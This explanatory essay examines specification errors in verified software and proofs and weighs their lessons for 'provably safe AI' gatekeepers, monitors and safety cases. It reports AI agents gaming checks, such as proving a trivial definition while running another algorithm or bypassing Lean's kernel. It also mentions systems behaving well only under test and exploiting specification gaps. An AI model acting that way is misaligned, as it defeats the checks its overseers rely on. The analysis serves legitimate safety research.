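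The agent gained nothing from writing its own specifications. In a separate test, only 56% of its specifications passed an audit, and the most common fault was covering only part of the behaviour the issue called for. Ma and colleagues also found that the specifications failed the audit in 92% of cases where the agent's fix failed the hidden tests, compared with 51% of cases where the fix passed.

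### Proving an easier theorem

AI systems that prove mathematical theorems face the same difficulty, because a proof assistant checks a proof only against the statement it is given. In November 2025, Harmonic's prover Aristotle produced a Lean proof of a published version of Erdős problem 124. The problem asks whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of certain given numbers, with each power of each number used at most once. Some early reports treated the proof as solving a problem that had been open for decades.

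The proof was valid, but the statement allowed the zeroth power, which always equals 1. Having 1s available makes it much easier to reach every number. An earlier version of the problem, from a 1996 paper, excluded the zeroth power, and the proof did not settle that harder version. Aristotle had not altered the statement or exploited a fault in Lean, as the bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture did.

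Selection makes misstated problems more likely to reach the headlines. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 unsolved problems, and someone has accidentally made 10 of them easy by misstating them. A prover that can solve only easy problems will solve just those 10, so all of its announced successes will be faulty even though only 1% of the collection is. A surprisingly short proof of a famous problem is therefore a good reason to check that the problem was stated correctly.

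### Weakening a specification to meet a deadline

Developers can also weaken the specification instead of proving that the system meets it. Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, argues that they must do one or the other, and that they make the final decision under a deadline. Sistany gives no example of a team weakening a specification because of a deadline. Such cases would be hard to find, since a weakened specification reads the same as one that was always weak.

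Weakening a specification can also be the right decision. Anyone trying to prove a correct program against Gemini's complicated interval condition would have needed to relax the condition. Pressure to weaken a specification can also arise without a deadline. Certora, for example, replaced Balancer's pricing formulas with simpler substitutes because the originals were hard for the Prover to handle.

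Sistany focuses mainly on a related number, the share of known security flaws a company fixes before releasing a product. Suppose a company finds 100 flaws and fixes 60, for a score of 60%. If it retires one of its scanners, finds only 70 flaws and fixes 55, its score rises to 79% even though it fixed fewer flaws. A team can raise its share of completed proofs in the same way, by deleting the obligations it cannot prove.

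Sistany's remedy is to publish the score with the scanners' settings and scope, so readers can see when a company has searched less thoroughly. A team verifying a system could likewise publish every obligation it dropped or assumed, and why.

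## Which specification errors recur, and what would have caught them?

Most of the failures fit one of seven patterns:

- Missing property: the specification leaves out something people need.
- Wrong property: the specification requires something that differs from what people need.
- False environment assumption: the proof relies on an untrue statement about users, networks, hardware or the unproved code around the system.
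- Channel outside the model: an attacker can observe something real, such as a delay, that the model doesn't contain.
- Combined parts: people verified the parts separately, but the parts go wrong together.
- Reuse: an assumption held in the system's old setting but not in its new one.
- Vacuous proof or false axiom: the proof would succeed whatever the program did, or it relies on a false statement that nobody checked.

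| Case | What people verified | What they missed | Pattern | How the error came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early sorting programs | Published proofs that the output is in order | Keeping the input's items | Missing property | Readers found a trivial program that passed |
| IronFleet | Machine-checked proof of server code | Running a repeated request only once | Missing property | Researchers disabled the feature and the proof still passed |
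| lean-zip | Machine-checked proof that decompression undoes compression | Malicious archives | Missing property | Fuzzing |
| FrodoKEM code | Automatic proof of no run-time errors | Correct encoding | Missing property | Tests with known answers |
| Balancer | Automatic proof of two properties of pool shares | Losses from rounding | Missing property | Theft |
| Mars Polar Lander | Reviews, and tests against requirements | Ignoring early touchdown signals | Missing property | Loss, then a chance discovery in a later test |
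| Smoothed classifiers | Paper proof for changes within a set distance | Larger changes that look natural | Missing property | Researchers' attack |
| Leftpad | Machine-checked proof about text length | Alignment on the screen | Wrong property | A Hebrew letter with several marks |
| libcrux decompression | Specification for a machine-checked proof that the build skipped | Correct rounding constant | Wrong property | An outsider read the specification |
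| MCAS | Certification | Repeated activation by one bad sensor | Wrong property | Two fatal crashes |
| Binary search | Paper proof | Integer overflow | False environment assumption | Bug report, about 20 years later |
| Needham–Schroeder | Paper proof in BAN logic | Dishonest insiders | False environment assumption | Researcher's attack |
| TLS 1.3 with external keys | Proofs by hand and by computer | A machine that connects to itself | False environment assumption | Researchers' attack |
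| SSH encryption, 2016 | Paper proof | Packet counters that differ | False environment assumption | Researchers' attack |
| CompCert | Machine-checked proof of a compiler | Size limit in a processor instruction | False environment assumption | Random testing |
| Chapar servers | Machine-checked proof | Lost and repeated packets | False environment assumption | Code review and fuzzing |
| Verdi | Machine-checked proof | Interrupted disk writes, limited memory | False environment assumption | Code review and fuzzing |
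| FSCQ | Machine-checked proof of a file system | Mistake in unproved connecting code | False environment assumption | Simulated crashes |
| MIPVerify | Exhaustive search for adversarial examples | Rounding | False environment assumption | Researchers' attack |
| A320 at Warsaw | Certification | A landing with one strut unloaded and slow wheels | False environment assumption | Fatal accident |
| Qantas 72 | Certification | Two sensor spikes 1.2 seconds apart | False environment assumption | Accident with injuries |
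| SSH encryption, 2002 | Paper proof | How much data the server accepts before it reacts | Channel outside the model | Researchers' attack |
| seL4 | Machine-checked proof of a kernel | Timing | Channel outside the model | Known limit, which researchers then measured |
| WPA2 | Separate paper proofs of handshake and encryption | Reinstalled keys | Combined parts | Researchers' attack |
| DAI | Separate proofs about each function | Two calls that unbalance the total | Combined parts | Automatic prover, once it had the whole equation |
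| Mars Climate Orbiter | Reviews and tests of separate programs | Different units | Combined parts | Loss |
| Ariane 5 | Reviews and tests that left out the new trajectory | Higher horizontal speed | Reuse | Loss |
| Hakuto-R | Simulated landings | A cliff on the new route | Reuse | Crash |
| Chapar photo example | Model checking of a client | Whether the photo was visible | Vacuous proof | Researchers read the check |
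| libcrux unpacking | Machine-checked proof with the solver off | A false lemma | False axiom | An outsider read the build files |
| Move coin contract | Automatic proof | Whether the creator may mint coins | False axiom | Auditors broke the code on purpose |

Some cases fit more than one pattern. The TLS analyses, for example, had a false assumption in one model and a weak property in another.

### Breaking the program on purpose

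A missing property is hard to notice because everything the specification does state can be correct. One way to look for omissions is to deliberately introduce a bug into the program and check whether the proof still succeeds. If it does, the specification may not require the behavior that the bug broke.

*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) automated this for Dafny programs. The tool makes one small change at a time, such as replacing < with ≤ or deleting a statement, and runs the verifier on each altered program, or mutant. It can make 40 kinds of change, ten of which came from bug fixes in real Dafny projects. It produced 118,458 mutants from 794 programs. The verifier rejected 65% of them and accepted 26%, and most of the rest were not valid programs.

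Some mutants are accepted because the change doesn't affect what the program does, not because the specification is weak. Amaral and colleagues read 284 accepted mutants from 24 programs and found that 157 behaved exactly like the original, 50 were unclear, and 77 pointed to five weak specifications. One of these specifications, for a method that adds a number to a search tree, required the result to be a valid search tree but didn't require it to contain the new number, so a method that added nothing would pass.

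The computation took 22 minutes per program on average, and one person spent eight hours reading mutants. At that rate, reading all 11,035 accepted mutants in methods that state what they guarantee would take about 310 hours. Language models had written four of the five programs, and other researchers had already found three of the weaknesses, so the yield is a little less impressive than the paper's phrase "real-world specifications" suggests.

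Fonseca and colleagues built a similar tool after finding IronFleet's missing requirement by hand, and ran it on each of three server functions. Depending on the function, the tool needed an average of between 18 and 8,015 random attempts to disable the handling of repeated requests without causing verification to fail.

Changing the rounding direction in Balancer's pricing code would probably not have broken Certora's proofs either, and learning that in 2022 would have been a useful warning. But damaging the code to see whether the proofs still pass only finds behavior that the program has and the specification doesn't require. Mars Polar Lander's software had no code for ignoring early signals, so there was no such code to damage. Gerhart and Yelowitz's absurd program test doesn't need a good program to start from and takes only a few minutes, but somebody has to think of the absurd program.

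### Proving that a specification is wrong

Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, mostly caught the opposite fault, specifications that are too strong. They translated parts of 43 software projects into Lean to test whether AI agents can write verified software. An agent that can't prove a specification may submit a proof that the specification is at fault, which can take three forms:

- The reference program violates the specification.
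- No program could meet the specification.
- Each of several specifications is achievable, but no program could meet them all.

These audits found 38 defective specifications in nine of the projects, about 1.4% of the 2,705 in the final set. Some of the defective specifications had passed human review. The true rate was probably higher, because the count excludes projects that the team audited but never finished.

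Mistranslated definitions accounted for 18 defects, 16 of them in one project. Another 17 specifications lacked a condition. Three of those were claims that combining two strings of bits preserves the length of the first, which is false if the second is shorter. Two specifications of Base64, a way of writing binary data as text, contradicted each other. One correctly treated "=" as padding, but the other rejected every character between "9" and "A" in the standard character table, a range that includes "=".

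The repairs also needed checking. A draft fix for four bit-counting specifications failed for strings longer than 2⁶⁴ bits, and the second AI auditor rejected it. That auditor otherwise added little, since both agents found 25 of the 38 defects. Preparing a project took several hours to a few days of human effort, plus about $60 of model use, but the paper doesn't give a separate cost for the audits.

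Ye and colleagues acknowledge that an audit can't establish that a specification is correct or complete. A sorting specification that accepts an empty list as output for any input would pass the audit, because a correct sorting program meets it too. In *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, Lahiri (2024) explains that no algorithm can close this gap because people express what they want informally, which leaves nothing precise to compare the specification with.

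The remaining option is to compare the specification with evidence from another source. Checking it against a few published input-output pairs would have exposed the wrong rounding constant in libcrux at almost no cost. For MCAS, the evidence had to come from testing pilots in a simulator that reproduced all the alarms, which is much more expensive.

### A proof that accepted anything

CertiK, a smart contract auditor, found a false axiom while verifying a contract that creates a new coin. The contract was written in the Move language, and its specification required the creator to end up with the right to mint more coins. The Move Prover accepted the contract. As a check, the auditors replaced the line that stores this right with one that destroys it, and the prover accepted that version too. It even accepted the specification `ensures false`, which no successful run can satisfy.

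The fault was in the specification of a library function that returns the address of the account owning the coin's code. The prover could not express the real address at the time, so the library's developers had written a placeholder stating that it was always 0. The contract requires its creator's address to be 0x1234, and the library then checks that the two addresses match. With the placeholder, this check always fails and stops the function, so the prover found no successful runs. The specification covered only successful runs, so any claim about them was trivially true.

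Two of the prover's options exposed the problem, one that looks for contradictory assumptions and one that looks for functions that always stop. Turning both on increased the run time from 1.07 to 1.15 seconds. CertiK now uses them routinely but warns that they miss some contradictions, so breaking the code on purpose is still worthwhile.

Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, which makes unproved assumptions easy to find. The grader in *Vero* rejected 368 results after checking their axioms. Most often, the agent had let the compiler calculate an answer, which bypasses Lean's kernel.

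The list would not have exposed a trick that one agent used on a shortest-path program. For the proof, the agent defined the function as whatever answer would satisfy the specification, which made the theorem trivial. It then attached a real algorithm for the computer to run. The algorithm's results matched the reference program's on 20,440 graphs, but the theorem didn't cover that algorithm. The grader now rejects the command that lets an agent prove a theorem about one definition and run another.

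### Testing what the proof assumes

False assumptions about networks and disks are fairly easy to test, because a tester can cause faults in real ones. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit called PK to do this. Its test programs connect directly to Verdi's shim layer, without the verified code, and check that messages and the log on disk survive intact. The fuzzer from their study disturbs the network and the disk and sends false error messages from the operating system. PK also includes the tool that damages programs, and some faulty inputs that a working verifier should reject.

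PK detects 13 of the 16 bugs in the study, including ten of the 11 in shim layers. It misses the crash from exhausted memory, Chapar's vacuous check, and a bug that made the verifier report success if a user interrupted it. The researchers designed PK around bugs they had already found, so it might do worse on a new system. Still, the code at the edges of a verified system is usually only a few hundred lines long, so testing it thoroughly is practical.

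Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, suggest an aid that takes even less work, an inventory of everything a verified program depends on. It lists the program's verifier, compiler, processor, operating system and other software, then the same items for each of those programs. The inventory for the cryptographic library HACL* has nine programs, and only HACL* itself and CompCert are verified. An inventory doesn't find bugs, but testers can use it to decide where to look for them.

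The other patterns need more thought about what to test:

- For a security protocol, the modeller has to let the attacker hold a legitimate key. The search itself can then be cheap, as Lowe's was.
- For combined parts, someone has to write down what each part needs from the others. Checking it can then be quick, as it was for DAI, or laborious, as it was for WPA2.
- For reuse, someone has to have recorded the limits within which the old system works, which Ariane's developers had not done.
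- For a channel outside the model, searching the model is useless. Someone has to list what a real attacker can observe, including delays and error messages, and compare the list with the model. Measuring a leak, as researchers did for seL4, also takes expertise in the hardware.

### How far do these cases generalise?

The table has 31 rows, but it can't show how often verified systems fail because it doesn't include how many systems people have verified. Researchers can publish an attack on a famous proof, and investigators write reports on crashes, but few people write about a verified program that ran for another year without incident. The row counts also don't show how common each pattern is. An accident, loss or theft revealed eight of the errors, and only one of those cases, Balancer, involved a formal proof. That is little evidence about whether proofs help, because none of the aircraft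 or spacecraft software had one.

It is also easy to call a failure a specification error afterwards, since someone can always write a property that would have excluded it. The table lists Mars Climate Orbiter under combined parts, but one of its programs violated a correct interface specification. IronFleet's developers don't accept that their omission was a bug.

A fairer test is whether someone could have written the property without knowing about the failure. The round-trip property missing from Balancer's proofs meets this test. So does "one faulty sensor must never pitch the aircraft down", but a rule about two spikes 1.2 seconds apart does not.

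Huang and colleagues surveyed more than 30 verified systems in use, including compilers, air traffic control software and an airport shuttle at Roissy. The recorded effort ranges from a quarter of a person-year to 250 person-years, the latter for software at the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The survey shows that verification is practical across many fields, but its table of systems doesn't record how often they failed afterwards. The survey also treats any downloadable system as deployed, and for proprietary systems it often relies on the developers' own documents.

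Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues (2025), in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, describe one success at Amazon Web Services. Over four years, they rebuilt the engine that decides whether to allow each request to the company's cloud, and verified it with Dafny. The engine handles a billion requests a second, and by their account they deployed it in 2024 without incident. They had an unusual advantage because the new engine had to behave like the old one. They could check their understanding of the requirements against a working system, which Balancer's verifiers and the designers of MCAS could not do.

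## What do these failures imply for provably safe AI?

Amazon's engineers could compare their specification with an engine that already worked, but researchers who hope to prove that advanced AI systems are safe have no such reference. They would have to describe mathematically how a system could affect the world and which effects are acceptable, and people have got both wrong in much simpler settings.

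### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines "guaranteed safe AI" as approaches that combine three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of harm, and must approve each output before it reaches the world.

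This safety specification concerns outcomes, so it corresponds to the requirement R in Zave and Jackson's framework, and the world model corresponds to the environment assumptions W. Most of the earlier proofs showed only that a program P satisfies a specification S of its inputs and outputs. A guaranteed safe system would need a proof that R holds, given W.

One example in the paper is a machine that makes DNA to order. The specification would reject any sequence whose risk of harmful use exceeds a cautious limit, and the world model would relate molecular structure to disease.

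Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Low levels | Middle levels | High levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None (0), or a trained simulator that nobody can inspect (1) | Models of cause and effect that a machine has learned (2) or experts have fully audited (3) | Verified simplifications of the laws of physics (4), or a specification that holds in every possible world (5) |
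| Safety specification (0–7) | None (0), human judges' intuitions (1), or ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets (2) | Hand-written rules for limited properties (3), logic with neural networks standing for some concepts (4), or AI-written parts that people audit (5) | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties (6), or everything people might want (7) |
| Verifier (0–10) | None (0), or tests (1–3) | Fuzzing (4–5), or a search that would cover every input if it ran forever (6–7) | A search with known coverage after a finite time (8), a sound bound on the probability of failure (9), or a proof short enough for people to read (10) |

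They want a verifier at level 8 or above for strong guarantees. A high level for one part doesn't make up for a low level for another. Certora's proofs about Balancer would probably rate level 9 for the verifier but only level 3 for the specification.

The case against relying on tests alone is fairly strong. Testers spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Tests are also poor at catching a system that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

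### Hardware that demands a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023) had already proposed a more absolute rule, under which powerful hardware would run a program only if it came with a proof that it met a specification. DNA synthesisers, drones and chip factories would likewise check a proof before acting. AI could write both the program and the proof, while people, with AI's help, kept control of the specification. Nobody would have to trust the AI, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The paper cites one checker with only 300 lines of Python.

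Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote the 2024 paper, but their own proposal differs from it. They expect that the programs people deploy will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. Dalrymple and colleagues accept any kind of AI system if a verifier can approve its output. They also accept probabilistic guarantees and recommend a portfolio of safety methods, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro call proof the only path to controllable AGI.

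The "only path" argument relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from them. Tegmark and Omohundro infer that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI may well find it. That is right if the axioms describe the computer exactly, but if they leave something out, a property can be proved and still fail on the real machine. For example, Spectre leaks secrets from processors that correctly implement their instruction-set specifications.

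Tegmark and Omohundro also think it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. That sentence is easy to write, but it allows someone to log in with a stolen password, because the password is valid. The attacker in the AsyncSSH version of Terrapin had a legitimate account too, and Spectre doesn't involve logging in.

They regarded writing the code and the proof as the two hard steps. AI has since become much better at both, as Philipp's project suggests. But the project's FrodoKEM encoding was still wrong because no proof obligation covered it.

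### Why the earlier failures count against these proposals

The Needham–Schroeder protocol has only three messages, yet specialists took 17 years to notice that a dishonest user could exploit them to impersonate someone else. A world model for an AI system that runs a supply chain or advises the public would have to include the people involved. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that an accurate, readable model of human behaviour would itself be an artificial general intelligence.

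Such a model would also be less tested than the ones that failed. Many of the earlier errors surfaced only after years of operation, or when an attacker or an accident exposed them. Engineers could then repair the flight software for the next aircraft, but they can't count on a chance to make repairs if the first failure is a catastrophe.

The other difficulty is that a capable AI system would choose among the actions the verifier permits, and the Goodhart effect makes its choice more likely than a typical permitted action to exploit a gap in the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise this and say that a specification may have to be highly accurate when the system plans well. They also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no incentive to optimise further. But a system that satisfies its specification may still pick the easiest or fastest acceptable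 plan, as the tool that preferred empty lists did.

Some proponents of provably safe AI have three answers to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee reflects how reliable the model is. The second is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The Ariane 5 case supports this, since a written limit on horizontal velocity would have given reviewers something to check. The third is that if AI systems can plan reliably enough to be dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because a dangerous plan needs an accurate model of only one way to cause harm, while a safety guarantee has to cover all of them.

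### Dickson's objections

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that nobody will soon get strong guarantees about AI in the physical world. His main comparison is with the Perseverance rover's 2021 Mars landing. Engineers had used a formal tool to rule out certain failures caused by bugs in the lander's software, but the tool guaranteed nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions to software, so about 80% would remain even if verification removed all the software risk. Verification would probably remove less than the full 20%, because Mars Polar Lander's fault was in its software requirements, and a proof that the software met them would have missed it.

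His other objections concern what a proof would need before it could start:

- Models: in 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a new virus can take years to show its effects.
- Data: mapping a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes.
- Help from AI: Dickson expects it to speed up proofs much more than modelling. He thinks major help with the whole problem would need superintelligence and so would come too late.
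- Checking: a buyer can't easily tell whether the DNA machine on the bench is the one that the proof describes. Someone using a chatbot over the internet has even less to go on.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds is just as doubtful about biology. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says that predicting the effects of DNA would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He welcomes AI tools that produce verified software but doesn't consider them a substitute for work on AI safety.

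Dickson's biological argument works against the broad version of the DNA proposal, in which the verifier bounds the risk from any sequence. It doesn't work against a narrower version in the same paper, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, because that doesn't require simulating bodies. He also says that advocates mostly hope to guarantee failure rates of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that the specification may contain probabilities of harm. This correction is fair for Dalrymple and colleagues, but less so for Tegmark and Omohundro, who write repeatedly about what an AI provably cannot do.

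### Which errors would the replies prevent?

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, answered its critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* and singled out Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds as the most substantive. The paper had already suggested several ways to cope with imperfect models and specifications, but each addresses only some of the recurring errors.

The most practical reply is to keep to a narrow domain, which reduces the number of environment assumptions and makes the specification short enough for somebody to try Gerhart and Yelowitz's absurd program test. But sorting is about as narrow as a task can be, and its specification still missed a property. Likewise, a synthesiser that refuses every sequence on a list may still make a harmful one that isn't on it.

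A conservative world model deals with false assumptions by allowing for more possibilities than will actually occur. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modeling people this way, by listing everything a person might do and requiring the verifier to show that the system is safe in every case. Cremers and colleagues similarly gave the attacker in their WPA2 model more power than a real one would have.

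It is hard to decide how wide a range of behaviour a model should allow. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs two seconds to stop. If the model assumes that pedestrians never exceed 3 metres per second, they can cover at most 6 metres in that time, so the car must watch everyone within 6 metres of its path. A child running at 6 metres per second covers 12 metres and breaks the assumption. If the model lets people move at any speed, only a parked car is safe. For an AI system that talks to people, even the list of possibilities is unclear. A reader commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would write a sound overestimate of human psychology. Allowing a wider range of values also does not help with a channel outside the model, such as timing, because a model with no clock has no delays to overestimate.

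Probabilities make the uncertainty visible, but the resulting guarantee can weaken quickly. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a proof covers n steps, the system should satisfy the specification with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose ε is one in a million and the system acts once a second. The guarantee then falls to about 92% after a day and 7% after 30 days. These are lower bounds, so the system may do much better. However, an ε estimated from ordinary behaviour may be too low for a system that plans, since the system may choose a plan that looks best only because the model is wrong about it.

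Comparing many candidate specifications can expose a wrong property. AI tools could look for cases where two candidates disagree, which would have caught the bad rounding constant in libcrux. The chance of catching a missing property depends on whether the specification writers forget the same things. If each of three specifications has a 20% chance of omitting a property, and the omissions are independent, all three omit it 0.8% of the time. If the writers share a blind spot, the figure could be as high as 20%. The two AI auditors that checked the specifications in *Vero* found mostly the same defects, so it would be risky to assume independence.

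A runtime monitor checks whether the world model still fits the sensor data and hands control to a backup system if it doesn't. This is meant to address failures caused by false assumptions and by reuse. A commenter on Ammann's post calls monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. That is a good objection to the word "guaranteed", but checking the world model during operation makes sense because the proof depends on it.

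Hakuto-R already had a check of this kind, and it rejected the correct reading. Ariane 5's backup ran the same software as the primary system. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a trustworthy backup, and point out that nobody can simply switch off the controller of a moving car. They also suggest approving a system for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues. That could prevent some reuse errors if someone updates the world model each time.

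None of these measures would reliably catch a false axiom. A world model that joins many smaller models could contain a contradiction, and in ordinary logic a verifier could then prove anything, as the Move Prover did. Writing the model as a runnable program, which Dalrymple and colleagues also discuss, would help because testers could check that it produces sensible outcomes. To combine the parts, someone would still have to write down what each one needs from the others.

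### One in a billion, if the argument is sound

The remaining reply is to treat proof as one layer of protection among several. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, provide a way to work out how much that helps. Let X be the harm and A the statement that the safety argument is sound, so that ¬A means it is unsound:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

Suppose a proof puts the probability of harm at 10⁻⁹. There is a 1% chance that the argument is unsound, perhaps because the world model omits something, and in that case a 1% chance of harm. Then

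P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 10⁻⁴

The real risk is about one in 10,000, which is 100,000 times the figure in the proof. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so a stronger theorem hardly matters:

| Change to the example | Probability of harm |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| The proof's figure falls to 10⁻¹² | 1 in 10,000 |
| The chance of an unsound argument falls to 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 |
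| An independent safeguard prevents 99% of the harm after the argument fails | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| An AI system looks for the flaw, and harm follows half the time | 1 in 200 |

The last row is a numerical example of the worry about capable AI. The overflow in binary search went unnoticed for years, but attackers searched for a way to exploit Balancer's rounding.

These inputs are only illustrative. Ord and colleagues used one in a thousand for both unknowns in their example and got just over one in a million. They offer some evidence that flawed arguments are common. One statistical model suggested that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Nobody has a comparable rate for verified systems.

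Their test case is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, but they also describe a flawed safety argument for an earlier collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The argument took about 30 steps and put the risk of one kind of disaster below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. If each step had even a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one. In fact, it mistakenly treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be around to observe the alternative. Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found the mistake after the collider had run for five years. Their corrected argument put the risk even lower, so an unsound argument can still have a true conclusion.

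Ord and colleagues split an argument into its background theory, its model and its calculations. A proof assistant removes most mistakes in calculation, but it takes the theory and the model as given. If there is a 0.1% chance that the theory is inadequate, a 1% chance that the model is, and a 0.1% chance that the calculations contain a mistake, perfect proof checking would reduce the chance of an unsound argument from about 1.2% to 1.1%.

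Extra layers help most if they fail for different reasons. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two components fail independently, each at most once in n trials, they fail together at most once in n² trials. Ariane 5's two navigation units did not fail independently. A test team, a monitor and a proof that all use the same world model could likewise share its errors.

A developer could put the whole argument into a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, including training, so a developer might have to make the case before a model exists. A proof could be part of the evidence, but the developer would also have to defend the world model and the choice of specification. A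 stands for the soundness of that whole argument.

### ARIA changes course

Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest test of these ideas described here. It began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

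ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* sought one team to develop the machine learning for this from early 2026. ARIA stopped the selection shortly before applications closed and explained why in a published interview (ARIA, 2025). The programme's leaders thought they would probably have chosen no team and expected ordinary progress in AI to supply many of the capabilities anyway. In its *Safeguarded AI* announcement, ARIA later named Dalrymple a technical adviser and Ammann the programme's director.

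In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann says that under the revised plan from May 2026, the £18 million for machine learning has gone to tools for modelling and verification. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, where specifications are comparatively tractable. This is a sensible retreat from the broadest hopes of 2024, given where verification has worked.

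The plan reports no results from the programme's own projects. Its main evidence that the approach can work comes from HACMS, an earlier American military programme in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. This is good evidence for verifying well-understood software, but little evidence for verifying a world model that includes human behaviour.

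Ammann accepts much of the lesson from past failures. She writes that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme is therefore funding work on tools to show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Her list of open problems also includes Dickson's question of whether a proof applies to the system at hand. ARIA opened another call for proposals in September 2026 and plans to notify applicants on 30 November, though it may fund none of them.
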